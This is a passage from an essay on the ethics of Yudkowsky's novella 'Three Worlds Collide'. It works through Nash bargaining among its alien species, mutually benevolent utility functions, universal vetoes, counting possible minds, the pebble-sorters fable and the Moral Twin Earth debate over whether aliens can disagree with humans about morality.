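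(u_B − d_B)(u_H − d_H)(u_S − d_S)

Tripling the Babyeaters' scale triples every product, so the ranking stays the same. Nash derived the rule from four conditions. The parties choose an outcome only if no other available outcome would make one of them better off without making another worse off. Their choice of units doesn't affect the result. Parties in identical positions gain equally. Removing an option that they would not have chosen doesn't change the result.

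If the disagreement point is the status quo, the three species have nothing to bargain over, because the Babyeaters lose 6 under the plan and 8 under the narrower change and would accept neither. Tossing a coin between options doesn't help, because any chance of a change leaves them worse off. The humans and Superhappies could agree between themselves to change only the children, since their gains of 7 and 6 give a product of 42, compared with 1 × 8 = 8 under the plan. But the Babyeaters would have no say in that agreement, even though it would be about them.

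The disagreement point changes if the Superhappies are prepared to fight. Suppose war would give the Babyeaters 1, the humans 2 and the Superhappies 5. The status quo is no longer available, because the Superhappies prefer war to it. If the parties must choose one of the other two options outright, the plan gives 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 and the narrower change gives 1 × 7 × 1 = 7. The plan is now the Nash solution, and the Babyeaters do better by accepting it than by fighting. The Superhappies' willingness to use force has changed the solution, even though no one's values have changed.

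*Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing large-scale suffering, argues that each side's weight in a compromise necessarily depends on its power, however much people's intuitions about fairness and democracy call for an equal say. It cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer settling to fighting, on terms that roughly reflect each side's chance of winning. On that view, the Babyeaters can expect very little, since they have almost no chance of winning. The essay adds that a person's own utility function can still weight every organism equally. A Superhappy could therefore sincerely believe in equal weight and still end up with a bargain that reflected the size of her fleet.

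### A deal imposed by force

Several readers denied that the plan was a compromise. One wrote that the Babyeaters' refusal showed it was one-sided, and that fair Babyeaters would not have proposed it if they had been the stronger side. Another thought the Superhappies should have kept offering more until the Babyeaters would accept, even if the Superhappies would then have rejected the deal. That would have given the two sides at least two positions to negotiate between.

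Yudkowsky replied to a related complaint, that the Superhappies had broken faith by destroying the Babyeater ship. He said that, from the Superhappies' standpoint, they had already made the cooperative offer and the Babyeaters had defected by refusing it. This explains how the Superhappies see themselves, but it is a poor defence because anyone who makes an offer could call it the cooperative one and treat a refusal as an attack.

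But a refusal doesn't prove that an offer was unfair. People sometimes turn down offers they would have been better off taking. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of Groupon, which rejected a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010 and had a market value below that by 2012. And if a slaveholder refused every price for his slaves, that wouldn't mean abolitionists had offered him too little.

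But a refusal is evidence of what a party stands to lose, and the Superhappies badly need that evidence because, as Yudkowsky described them, they are weak at modelling minds they can't mate with. They don't share the human attachment to one's present self or to individual choice, so as far as they can tell, they are offering humans a good trade in units of utility. In the ending where humanity submits, a quarter of Akon's crew commit suicide after learning the terms. The participant in *[SEQ RERUN] Three Worlds Decide* said Akon should have pointed out the likely suicides, among other things. If the plan is worth −3 to humans instead of 3, its sum falls from 15 to 9, which is worse than leaving everything alone.

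But the Superhappies couldn't simply believe whatever the other species told them. If stronger refusals always won larger concessions, every species would have a reason to exaggerate, and the tripled scale shows how much it could gain.

The objection is a good reason not to call the plan a "compromise", since the Babyeaters never agreed to it. But it doesn't show that the Superhappies should leave the Babyeaters alone, because the Babyeater adults also impose the status quo on their children by force, and they offer the children no compensation.

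### Compensation that nobody asked for

A reader of the fifth part noticed that the humans never asked the Superhappies to acquire a sense of humour. Human morality doesn't require aliens to be funny, so the Superhappies could have stayed as they were. The reader thought Akon should have told them this and held out for better terms, under which humans would give up bodily pain and the worst anxiety and depression but keep the rest.

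A change in the Superhappies compensates humans only to the extent that humans wanted it. If a man takes over his neighbour's garden and learns to love the neighbour's favourite music to make up for it, the neighbour still has no garden, however much effort that took. If humans place no value on Superhappy jokes, dropping the jokes from the plan would save the Superhappies the trouble and leave humans no worse off. The plan would then fail even the mild condition that it should not miss such gains.

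Some humans would be pleased to find that aliens laughed, so the jokes may be worth something. That is an external preference, however, and anyone who excludes such preferences would give it no weight. The Babyeaters are different because they care intensely about what other species do. The Superhappies may have gone wrong by offering both species the same kind of concession.

The Superhappies also overlooked less drastic changes. One reader proposed leaving pain off by default and letting adults switch it on if they wanted it. This would answer the Lady 3rd's argument about children and take much less from the adults. The Superhappies could also have changed their own empathy. When Akon suggests that they must value the pain they feel for others, the Lady 3rd says they never thought to exclude pain from a general capacity to feel what others feel. If they met a species they could not repair,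 they would replace this empathic pain with an urge to relieve suffering. A reader observed that humans could give much the same excuse for keeping their own pain, since nobody has worked out how to remove it without damaging other things they value.

### Merging again and again

Another reader wondered what would happen to the Superhappies if they kept meeting new species and changing themselves each time. Suppose they blend their current values half and half with the newcomers' at each meeting. Their original values have a weight of one half after one merger, one quarter after two, and 1/1024 after ten, while the values of the species they met last have a weight of one half. A species' influence would depend on when the Superhappies met it, which is hard to reconcile with treating species equally.

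The remedy is to count the species that have already joined, so that after ten mergers each of the eleven gets a weight of one eleventh. The merged population would have to keep track of whose values it had absorbed, and the eleventh species would have to accept being outnumbered ten to one. The Lady 3rd doesn't explain whether the three species would count as three or as one when they next met another species.

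Someone who believes in equal weight has no reason to mind if her own species' values end up with a one-eleventh share, because she thinks that is what they deserve. The objection is a bigger problem for the Superhappies, who insist that their total pleasure must not fall significantly. Each loss of 2 per cent might seem insignificant, but about 35 of them would cut the total in half.

One reader had a different worry about convergence. He argued that if everyone came to wear blue jeans, drink Coke and listen to rock and roll, then in sixty years even people who loved all three would enjoy life less, because new ideas depend on variety. If he is right, each species has a self-interested reason to want the others to stay somewhat different.

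### Whether the Superhappies would offer the same terms from weakness

Akon defends the Superhappies to his crew. He says they offered humans more than humans were going to offer the Babyeaters, and he has the impression that they would have proposed the same solution whether or not they were the stronger side. He is right about the humans, because nobody in the crew had thought of compensating the Babyeaters. The crew's best suggestion had been to alter the Babyeater children, sterilise the adults and imprison any who resisted, or, if prison cost too much, to kill most of them and keep enough alive to preserve the culture.

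The Lady 3rd's behavior gives his impression some support. Before describing the plan, she says she ought to hear the humans' own proposal, so that hers doesn't influence it. She also commits her species to eating infants, which would be strange for a conqueror to volunteer.

Still, it isn't surprising that the Superhappies would propose this plan from a position of weakness, because they gain a lot from it, going from 0 to 8 in the invented example. A poor man who proposes that everyone share their money equally may be sincere, but the same proposal from a rich man would be stronger evidence of fairness. A better test is whether the Superhappies would accept a plan under which they lost as much as the Babyeaters lose under this one, where they drop from 10 to 4. Their insistence on keeping nearly all their pleasure suggests that they might not.

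The equal rule gives two answers here, as it did for the surprise party. The Superhappies can honestly say they would welcome the plan if they imagine being the weaker species but keeping their own values, but if they imagine also having the Babyeaters' values in place of their own, they would have to refuse it, as the Babyeaters did.

Akon's defence also covers only the terms of the offer, while most of the readers' anger was about the use of force to impose them. A Superhappy ship too weak to fight could have made the same offer, but when the Babyeaters refused, it would have had to improve the offer or leave.

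## Two species that defer to each other: when equal treatment gives no answer

The Superhappies' plan at least picks an outcome, since each of the three species wants something definite and a weighted sum turns their wishes into a single ranking. According to the paralysis objection, equal treatment will often fail to pick one, because opposing wishes cancel out.

Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, imagines a universe with two inhabitants. Chris cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy cares only about preventing them. If Dorothy cares twice as much, Tomasik gives her view twice as much weight, so Chris should not build. Their preferences would cancel out only if they were equally strong. Neither outcome would then be worse, so a coin toss could decide.

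So a clash of wishes alone does not stop someone who gives them equal weight from making a decision. She has a more serious problem if the wishes refer to each other, if everyone has the right to block a change, or if there is no limit to the number of minds she has to count.

### Wishes about each other's wishes

Imagine that species A and B find an empty planet, which they can farm or leave wild. Going only by what each species wants for itself, farming is worth 10 to A and 4 to B, and leaving the planet wild is worth 6 to A and 9 to B. (Assume they have somehow agreed on a common scale.) Each species also cares how satisfied the other is. If a and b are the values of an option to each species for its own sake, and k is how much each cares about the other's utility, then

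u_A = a + k·u_B

u_B = b + k·u_A

With k = 1/2, farming gives A a utility of 16 and B a utility of 12. These values are consistent, because 16 is 10 plus half of 12, and 12 is 4 plus half of 16.

But half seems too little for a symmetrist, who would want each species to care about the other's satisfaction as much as its own wishes, which means setting k to 1. For farming, A's utility is then 10 plus B's, and B's is 4 plus A's. A's utility would have to be 14 more than itself, which is impossible. Any increase in A's happiness raises B's by the same amount, which raises A's again, without end.

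In *Games of Love and Hate*, the economists Ray and Vohra (2020) give nearly the same example, in which each person's utility is 1 plus the other's. In another of their examples, each person's utility is the square root of the other's. Both utilities could then be 0 or both could be 1, so the equations don't determine whether two people who love each other will be happy or unhappy together.

With k = 1, there is a solution only if a + b = 0. If an option is worth 4 to A and −4 to B, for example, any two utilities work as long as A's is 4 higher. If neither species has any wishes of its own, a and b are both 0 for every option. Any number then works as long as both species have the same one, so the equations don't rank the options. Two friends have this problem when each wants to eat wherever the other wants to eat.

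Caring more about the other species doesn't help. With k = 2 the equations have a solution again, but farming scores −6 for A and −8 for B, and both species appear to do better when either gets less. Ray and Vohra call such a solution absurd. They quote the economist David Pearce, who pointed out that if one person lost 1 unit, the other would lose 2, then the first would lose another 4, and so on without end. They also draw on *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, which includes a puzzle about a Romeo and Juliet who love spaghetti and each other.

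Adding more species makes a solution harder to find. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, showed how to analyze well-behaved systems of this kind with the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. In the simplest case, the weights each species puts on the others' utilities must add up to less than 1. With three species and equal weights, each weight must be below 1/2, so the value of k that worked for A and B fails once a third species joins. With eleven species, each weight must be below 1/10.

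### Counting each wish once

The equations have a sensible solution whenever k is below 1. The table shows what happens as k rises, with each cell giving A's utility and then B's.

| | Own wishes only (k = 0) | k = 1/2 | k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm the planet | 10, 4 | 16, 12 | 71.6, 68.4 |
| Leave it wild | 6, 9 | 14, 16 | 74.2, 75.8 |

At k = 1/2 the species still disagree, because A prefers farming and B prefers wilderness. Once k passes 0.8, A changes its mind and they agree. Solving the equations shows why:

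u_A = (a + k·b) / (1 − k²)

The denominator is the same for every option, so A ranks options by a + k·b, and B ranks them by b + k·a. As k approaches 1, the utilities grow without limit, but both rankings approach the ranking by a + b.

A symmetrist can therefore skip the equations and compare a + b for each option. Farming scores 14 and wilderness scores 15, so the two species leave the planet wild. Each species gives what the other wants for itself the same weight as what it wants for itself, but gives no extra weight to the other's wish to please it.

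In *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, Bergstrom (2004) recommends much the same for humans. Alice and Bob could pay an extra $250 a month for a larger flat with a study that only Alice would use and a lounge that only Bob would use. Each would pay $100 for their own room and $50 for the other to have theirs. These values add up to $300, which seems to justify the rent. But if they split the cost, each pays $125 for a room worth $100, and each also minds that the other is $25 worse off. Counting their affection for each other has led them to rent a flat that makes them both unhappy. Their private values add up to only $200, which is less than the extra rent, so they should not take the flat.

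Leaving out the affection may look like a failure to take people's wishes seriously. Bergstrom reports that the economist Hanemann objected, arguing that a value held out of altruism is as legitimate as any other. Altruistic values can also be large. In a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest that Bergstrom describes, people in Greensboro, North Carolina, said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for the whole state as for themselves alone.

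But Alice and Bob went wrong because they counted the pleasure each took in the other's room and forgot the displeasure each took in the other's rent. If A and B count their concern for each other consistently, the ranking stays the same. At k = 1/2, their utilities total 28 for farming and 30 for wilderness, exactly twice the 14 and 15 they get without the concern. Leaving the concern out therefore gives the same ranking where the equations work, and it also gives one at k = 1, where they don't.

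Counting concern for the other species matters more when only one species has it. Suppose B cares fully about A's satisfaction, while A cares only about itself. Counting B's concern adds A's 10 to B's score for farming and A's 6 to B's score for wilderness. The totals become 24 for farming and 21 for wilderness, so A gets its farm. B would lose the wilderness because of its own generosity, and every species would have a reason to become more selfish. Tomasik also worries about double counting, though he thinks it may seem strange mainly because real people care so much about themselves.

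Bergstrom (2006) puts a condition on this solution. Private values are the right ones to add if people's concern for others respects those others' private preferences. B's wish that A get whatever A wants meets the condition, but the Superhappies' wish that humans stop feeling pain does not, because many humans want to keep their pain. Dropping B's wish loses no information, since it only repeats what A wants, but dropping the Superhappies' wish would leave out something that nobody else in the count has asked for. A symmetrist who wants to exclude it needs a different argument, such as Dworkin's, which faces the difficulties raised by the Babyeater case.

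### When everyone has a veto

"Equal terms" can also be taken to mean that no party may overrule another, which would give each party a veto over any change. The Babyeaters would veto both proposed changes, as they did when the disagreement point was the status quo, and their children would keep dying.

The problem extends far beyond aliens. Tomasik describes an unempathic billionaire who walks past a homeless girl in winter. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Buying the girl a coat would not qualify, because the billionaire would lose the price of the coat and gain nothing he cares about. Bergstrom quotes the economist John Hicks on the same difficulty: "Every simple economic reform inflicts a loss on some people."

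When every party has a veto, each added party makes change harder. If each has a one in ten chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others, then three parties will let it through 73 per cent of the time, twenty parties 12 per cent, and a hundred parties about once in 38,000 proposals. A veto protects people from becoming worse off, but it doesn't help those who are already badly off and may have had no say in how that came about.

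A defender of vetoes could reply that the children should have them too. But then the children veto the eating and the adults veto the rescue, and if there is no third option, everything is forbidden. The usual way to avoid this is to apply vetoes only to changes, but then whoever shaped the status quo can preserve it by vetoing any change. A law that required every slaveholder and every slave to consent to abolition would treat both groups alike on paper, but a single slaveholder could block abolition.

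One remedy is to pay the objectors, and Hicks thought the main practical merit of his approach was that it drew attention to compensation. This works when objectors would accept some payment, but it rewards those who hold out for more. If a canal would bring a valley £100 and cost each of two farmers £10, each farmer could refuse to sign for less than £60, and the valley would get no canal. There may be no payment that the Babyeater adults would accept.

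A better remedy limits each veto to the holder's own affairs. The child could refuse to be eaten, and the parent could refuse medical treatment but not veto the child's escape. This remedy again depends on the premise that each creature's life is its own, which the Babyeaters reject. It can also leave everyone worse off, as the economist Amartya Sen argued in 1970. Suppose two neighbours each enjoy playing loud music, but dislike hearing the other's more than they enjoy playing their own. If each controls only his own radio, both will play, although both would prefer that neither did.

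Ray and Vohra found conditions under which this can't happen. If people care about each other's actions only through how well off the others end up by their own standards, and if their interdependent utilities settle at unique, stable values, then whenever nobody wants to change their own choice, nobody can improve the outcome without making someone worse off. Species A and B meet these conditions when k = 1/2 and each one's choices affect the other only through the chooser's own welfare. The Babyeaters don't, because they care whether other species eat their own young, not just whether those species are content.

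A preference can also act as a veto if it is infinitely strong. Tomasik considers a person who would not accept one second of torture in return for eternal bliss. Taken literally, that refusal would outweigh any number of finite wishes. If a second person wanted the opposite infinitely strongly, the sum would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Tomasik would treat the refusal as extremely strong but finite, partly because he thinks it wrong for one person's preference to dominate everyone else's. His estimate of the preference's strength therefore depends partly on a judgement about fairness.

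### If every possible mind counts

Some utilitarians want to satisfy preferences wherever they occur, including those of beings in distant parts of the universe, or in other universes, that humans will never meet. This view is multiverse-wide preference utilitarianism. (Cooperating with such beings for mutual benefit is a different idea.)

In one online discussion of it, a critic observed that beings outside the observable universe might outnumber those inside it by nearly infinity to one, in which case even their faint preferences about our part of the universe would outweigh our strongest ones. He expected the most widespread preferences to be those that evolution produces everywhere, such as a drive for power and resources, and he thought that any argument for promoting these over dance, ritual and personality must contain a mistake. A defender replied that humans are probably a fairly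 typical civilisation, so many others should also develop rules against killing and needless suffering. The defender added that many civilisations might be glad to let others make their own strange art.

They disagreed about which preferences would win, but on either account some would. Preferences don't cancel out merely because there are many minds, but they could if possible minds count as well as actual ones. For any mind with a utility function u, we can imagine another with the utility function −u. If the first gives an outcome 7, the second gives it −7, and the two sum to 0. If we pair every possible mind this way, every outcome scores 0, from a flourishing civilisation to a lifeless galaxy.

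The result is worse than a tie, because there are infinitely many minds to add. The series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, for example, gives 0 when grouped as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … but 1 when grouped as 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + …. The verdict on an outcome could therefore depend on the order in which someone counted the minds.

If what counts is whether the world matches a mind's wishes, a mind can have a stake in the matter even if it never exists. A possible species might want Mars to be covered in tulips whether or not the species is there to see them. If its wishes count, they count against leaving Mars bare, even if nobody ever creates the species.

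The simplest reply is that only actual minds count. Actual preferences don't come in opposing pairs, because natural selection produces many creatures that want to survive and very few that want to die young. A symmetrist can defend this restriction without favouring her own species, because she owes equal treatment to others, and a merely possible mind isn't someone she can owe anything to. She still has to decide how to treat minds whose existence depends on her choice, and which actual things have minds. Tomasik would give a thermostat's "preference" for 22.5 degrees an extremely small weight, and would rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for thirty seconds.

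The restriction also fails if reality is so large that every possible mind exists somewhere. Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* describes a related problem that arises even without opposing minds. If the world already contains infinite pleasure and infinite pain, no act changes either total, so all acts are equally good under a theory that people should maximise pleasure and minimise pain. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis.

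Others reply that minds should count according to how common they are. If beings who want to live make up 60 per cent of all minds and beings who want the reverse make up one in a billion, the second group offsets very little of the first. Because the shares add up to 1, the total stays finite as long as no preference is too strong. But "common" is hard to define when there are infinitely many of everything. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome that physics allows happens in some branch of reality, and some people treat branches with a smaller quantum weight as less real. Others object that distance doesn't make a person's suffering matter less, and ask why a small branch weight should.

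How common a preference is also depends on how finely one describes it. A liking for the pointed arches of Islamic architecture may be widespread in the universe if it is described as a taste for art, but confined to Earth if it is described as a taste for those arches.

A milder version of the same problem arises without infinities. In a discussion of cosmopolitan values, one participant remarked that someone who fully embraced diversity of values would seem to have no preferences or priorities left, since anything would be acceptable. Cosmopolitans normally welcome other ways of life because they expect to find friendship, curiosity or happiness in them, and they would have less reason to welcome one that had none of these. They can keep their priorities by saying which differences they welcome and why, but then they are judging other values partly by their own.

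### Which versions are paralysed

Equal weighting gives no answer if it counts full mutual deference in addition to the wishes that deference repeats, or if it counts every possible mind. A symmetrist who counts only what a finite number of actual beings want for themselves, and gives no wish infinite weight, always gets an answer, because she is adding up a finite list of finite numbers. She still has to put different species' wishes on a common scale, and a mistake there will give her a wrong answer rather than no answer.

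Someone who accepts equal standing, and so grants that her values are no more correct than a Babyeater's, can still act on them. A football fan can admit that the other side's supporters have as much reason for their loyalty as he has for his, and still cheer for his own team. A critic could fairly object that going to war is different from cheering. Someone who accepts equal standing may want to be more careful before she uses force, but she can still act.

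The equal-treatment rule can forbid every option if it covers failures to act. Suppose Akon's crew would not accept outsiders taking human children from their parents by force, or standing by while someone ate those children. If the rule covers both actions and failures to act, the crew may neither rescue the Babyeater children nor leave them. If it covers only actions, the crew may always go home, but the rule never requires them to help. They could avoid both results by comparing the two policies instead of testing each one separately, and asking which they would rather have outsiders follow towards humans. Most people would probably choose rescue if they imagined themselves as the child, though they might choose differently if they imagined themselves as a parent who believed the sacrifice was right.

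## The pebble sorters: whether aliens disagree with humans about morality

A human can act on her own values while granting that they are no more correct than a Babyeater's, but perhaps she doesn't have to grant this. Comparing two species' values for correctness makes sense only if both species have tried to answer the same question, and Yudkowsky thinks they have not. He explained why in a series of blog posts in the summer of 2008, about six months before the novella, and one of those posts is a fable.

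### The war over 1,957 pebbles

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) describes a species that cares only about building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones, though none of its members can explain what makes a heap correct. Their early heaps held 23 or 29 pebbles. Then a leader named Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and his admirers built many more like it. Over the following centuries, educated sorters turned against these heaps, and eventually all of them were scattered. Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 pebbles beside a heap of 19, which persuaded even the country building the disputed heaps to stop.

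A heap is correct if it holds a prime number of pebbles, meaning a number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Yudkowsky never states this rule, and at least one reader missed it until another commenter pointed it out. Biko was wrong because 91 is 7 × 13. The philosopher's two heaps were the prime factors of 1,957.

Biko's admirers failed by the standard they were trying to meet, and anyone who could do long division, even a visiting human, could have told them so. The sorters known as Heap Relativists are therefore mistaken when they conclude from these disputes that nothing makes a heap incorrect and that opinions merely drift. Once they had checked the arithmetic, the human and the sorters would agree about which heaps are correct, but she would still have no wish to build one. The sorters would find her life pointless, even though she had made no mistake about numbers.

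The fable is also a warning about artificial intelligence. A machine could know that 8 is not prime and build heaps of 8 anyway. Yet most of the sorters, who are about to build thinking machines, assume that any mind so clever would see at once that a heap of 8 is incorrect.

### How the argument goes

Yudkowsky thinks the human word "right" works like the sorters' word "correct". It names a fixed standard, and humans happen to be creatures that care about it. He spread the argument over several posts, but it runs roughly like this:

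1. Two speakers disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and at least one of them can be mistaken about it.
2. Humans who call an act right are judging it by a standard concerned with such things as life, happiness and fairness. Nobody can write the whole standard down, so people often misapply it.
3. The standard does not mention humans. Evolution explains why humans care about it, but whether an act meets it does not depend on what anybody cares about.
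4. Babyeaters who use the word that humans translate as "right" are judging by a different standard, which eating children meets.
5. So a human who says that eating children is wrong and a Babyeater who applies its own word of praise to the practice can both be speaking truly. They want different things, but they do not disagree about morality.
6. Anyone who asks whether humans should follow their own standard or the Babyeaters' is using the human word "should", and by that standard humans should save the children.

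The first step comes from *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, which Yudkowsky published in the same month as the fable. He applied the argument to his own aliens, the Babyeaters, in a 2010 discussion, *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*. The opening post had treated humans and Babyeaters as holding different views of one subject. Yudkowsky replied that they were talking about different subjects, and that the translation programs had wrongly rendered both species' words as "morality". With a better translation, he thought, the two species would agree about what is moral and about what the Babyeaters' word covers. They would also agree that each species finds different considerations compelling.

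The third step separates Yudkowsky's view from the simpler view that "right" means whatever humans want. If a drug made everybody on Earth enjoy cruelty, the simpler view implies that cruelty would become right, whereas Yudkowsky's implies that people would have stopped caring about what is right. Similarly, a disease that gave the sorters a taste for even numbers would not make 8 prime.

It also changes the reason a human gives for the rescue. One participant in the 2010 discussion thought the correct reply to "why do what humans prefer?" was simply that humans prefer it. Yudkowsky replied that children shouldn't die, and should live and be happy and have fun. Similarly, a sorter asked why she had scattered a heap of 91 would point to the factors, if she knew about them, and would not mention her species' dislike of the heap.

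### What the Babyeaters can say back

People usually call a choice arbitrary when they expect a justification and find none. A human who stops a Babyeater from eating its child has a very good justification. She can admit that her concern for children is an accident of evolution and that she could not persuade a Babyeater to share it. These facts concern how she came to care and whom she can persuade, not whether it is bad for the child to die.

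The Babyeaters can reason the same way about their own word. To keep the words apart, Yudkowsky puts "p-" in front of the sorters' terms, so scattering a heap of 91 is "p-right". If we put "b-" in front of the Babyeaters' terms, then one should save the child and b-should eat it. Humans are better than Babyeaters, and Babyeaters are b-better than humans. Both species could accept all of these sentences. The human would add that b-rightness gives her no reason to do anything, and the Babyeater would add that rightness gives it no b-reason to do anything.

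Equal standing is the claim that no species' values are more correct than another's, and whether this leaves it true depends on what "correct" means. If the word has its ordinary human meaning, human values are more correct and equal standing is false. If it means "correct by a standard that both species already accept", neither set of values is more correct where the two conflict. Some people want a third meaning, correctness by no particular standard. In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), Yudkowsky replies that anyone who spells out what "really better" means will get one more way of ranking things, which some minds will care about and others won't.

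The lettered words make the two species look further apart than they are. Babyeaters value honour and friendship, and they held their fire when Akon held his. A human and a Babyeater might therefore genuinely disagree about whether a captain had broken a truce. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* allows for this, because two speakers can share a question if their standards are close enough to give the same answer to it. Their standards give different answers about eating children.

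The Babyeaters' message to the humans is harder for Yudkowsky to explain, because it gives reasons for eating one's young. If their word simply meant eating children, the practice would deserve the word by definition, and there would be no point in arguing that it did. Yudkowsky could answer that speakers often don't know what standard they are following, as the pebble sorters don't, having never heard of primes. Still, the Babyeaters seem to use their word much as humans use "right", to tell others how to live.

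### Winning by definition

Several participants in the 2010 discussion thought that Yudkowsky had got his conclusion by choosing what "should" means. One of them parodied the argument by applying it to Spaniards. In the parody, morality is about protecting freedoms, so Spaniards who seem to disagree are talking about something else, and a better translation program would clear the matter up. He then gave an example without a language barrier, in which a defender of slavery says that abolitionists are talking only about "abolitionism", not morality. But the Spanish word *ética* plainly means ethics, and the defender of slavery disagreed with abolitionists about morality itself and was wrong.

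*By Which It May Be Judged* answers the general complaint. Three people find a pie in unclaimed territory. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks a third each is fair, and Xannon thinks fairness means giving everyone's idea of fairness equal weight. Yudkowsky sides with Yancy. He says that defining "fair" as whatever everyone thinks is fair is circular, because it leaves them nothing to have an opinion about. Zaire's opinion therefore need not count in deciding what the word means.

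Xannon is in effect a symmetrist about fairness, and her proposal is less circular than Yudkowsky suggests. Suppose Zaire claims that it is fair for him to have everything, and Xannon averages the three opinions, including her own. If z is Zaire's share on her view, then

z = (1 + 1/3 + z) / 3

which gives z = 2/3, with a sixth of the pie for each of the others. So the method does produce an answer here, though it would not if all three people were Xannons. Its real fault is that it rewards Zaire for making a greedy claim.

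The parody about Spaniards needs a different reply. Yudkowsky thinks humans should presume that they share a standard, because they have similar minds and can easily be mistaken about what it implies. In his example, Bob and Sally disagree about abortion. Bob may have false beliefs about what a fetus can feel. He may have been confused about consciousness when he decided what counts as a person. Or his religious upbringing may still influence him even though he has decided to disregard it. In each case, Sally can tell him he is wrong by a standard he already accepts. Yudkowsky would say two parties have nothing to argue about only when one of them is something like a machine whose sole goal is to make paperclips.

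Defenders of slavery relied on many false claims about the people they enslaved, so the presumption is reasonable in their case. But relying on it means that whether people disagree depends on their psychology. The philosopher Richard Chappell, whose objection prompted the post about Bob and Sally, thinks Bob could be mistaken even if no fact or argument would persuade him. If a slaveholder were like that, Yudkowsky could still say that owning slaves was wrong, but he would also have to say that the slaveholder spoke truly, in a slightly different language, when he called it permissible. Chappell considers this a serious problem, because people ordinarily think that someone can be wrong even if nothing would persuade him.

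Humans may not share one standard either. A reader of *By Which It May Be Judged* worried that people's moral intuitions may already differ too widely for us to speak sensibly of what "we" value. Another, in the discussion of Bob and Sally, said that his highest goal was his own happiness and that he had several times been unable to have a sensible moral conversation with people who believed in altruism. Replying to a related doubt, Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if there were no psychopaths who would refuse a pill for their condition even if they knew everything relevant. This is a bold guess, since it covers several billion people. His claim that quarrels alone are weak evidence of different standards is better supported, because the sorters quarrelled for millennia while sharing exactly the same one. By 2012 he accepted that in some disputes over what is "fair", people may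 just want different things.

If he is wrong about human unity, neighbors may be in the same position as humans and Babyeaters. They could still live together peacefully, but they could not rely on argument to settle what they owe each other.

### Moral Twin Earth

The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons developed a more general argument against views on which aliens and humans talk past each other. They adapted Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is not H2O. When people there say "water is not H2O", they don't contradict anyone on Earth, because the two populations are talking about different liquids.

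Chappell explains the moral version in *Moral Twin Earth* (2011). Suppose people on Earth praise and blame acts according to whether they maximise happiness, while people on an otherwise similar planet do so according to whether acts obey Kant's categorical imperative, which forbids acting on principles that one could not will everyone to follow. Now suppose a theory says that "right" refers to whatever property governs a population's praise and blame. If an Earth doctor says it is right to kill one patient to save five and a doctor from the other planet says it is not, the theory implies that both are speaking truly about different properties. Yet the doctors seem to disagree, whereas the two populations in the water example did not.

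Horgan and Timmons aimed this objection at moral naturalism, which treats moral facts as a kind of natural fact. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* reports that many philosophers think any version of naturalism is hopeless if the objection applies to it. Yudkowsky accepts the conclusion that Horgan and Timmons find absurd, at least for minds that differ enough. His example helps his case because sorting pebbles seems remote from morality. The Babyeaters are closer to the inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth, since they praise heroes, punish traitors and struggle with temptation.

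In 1952 R. M. Hare made a similar point with a missionary who lands among cannibals. The missionary's phrasebook translates a local word as "good", but the cannibals use it for bold men who collect many scalps, while he uses "good" for gentle people who collect none. Hare thought they obviously disagreed, so the word had to mean the same to both. He concluded that it was used mainly to commend things and only secondarily to describe them.

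Plunkett and Sundell (2013) reject this step from real disagreement to shared meaning. People can argue about whether a racehorse is an athlete while agreeing on every fact about the horse. They may mean different things by "athlete", but they are in conflict over how to use the word and which animals deserve the honour. Finlay (2017) describes relativists who go further and argue that much ordinary moral disagreement does not involve incompatible claims. David Merli's *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) suggests that "right" might name different properties on the two planets while the last "ought" before a person acts expresses a decision. The two doctors would then still be in conflict over whether to kill the patient.

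Yudkowsky could accept all this. A human and a Babyeater standing over a child would be in conflict about what to do even if they agreed on every fact, including the facts about what is right and what is b-right. Their conflict differs from that of two passengers who want the same seat, whom nobody would describe as disagreeing about morality. The Babyeaters want humans to start eating children, whereas neither passenger thinks the other ought to want him to have the seat. Using the passengers as an objection to Merli's suggestion would therefore be unfair. Even so, a conflict between decisions does not show that either decision is correct.

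The argument about Moral Twin Earth depends on people's sense that the two populations disagree, and experiments suggest that this sense weakens as the other party becomes stranger. In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Sarkissian, Park and colleagues asked 223 students in New York about a man who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and about a man who stabs a passer-by to test a knife. In each case, a classmate calls the act wrong and a second person calls it permissible. Students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two must be mistaken. The average was 5.4 when the second person was a fellow student, 4.4 when he belonged to an isolated warrior tribe, and 3.2 when he was a "Pentar", an alien who cares mainly about increasing the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. Students in Singapore showed a weaker version of the same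 pattern.

Pentars are nearly pebble sorters, so the result gives Yudkowsky some support. But an average of 3.2 is not far below the midpoint of 4, and the students' answers varied widely. The question also doesn't distinguish students who thought that both parties were right about one subject from those who thought they were discussing different subjects. Sousa, Allard and Piazza (2021) dispute the relativist reading in *Folk moral objectivism*, arguing that when people see a harmful act as unjust, they think only the person who condemns it is right. Some students may simply have doubted that a Pentar understood what killing a child involves.

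### If one species is simply mistaken

Moral realists can easily explain the sense of disagreement. They hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes, so if humans and Babyeaters make opposite claims about the winnowing, at least one species is wrong. In the survey quoted in the 2010 discussion, 56.3 per cent of philosophers supported moral realism.

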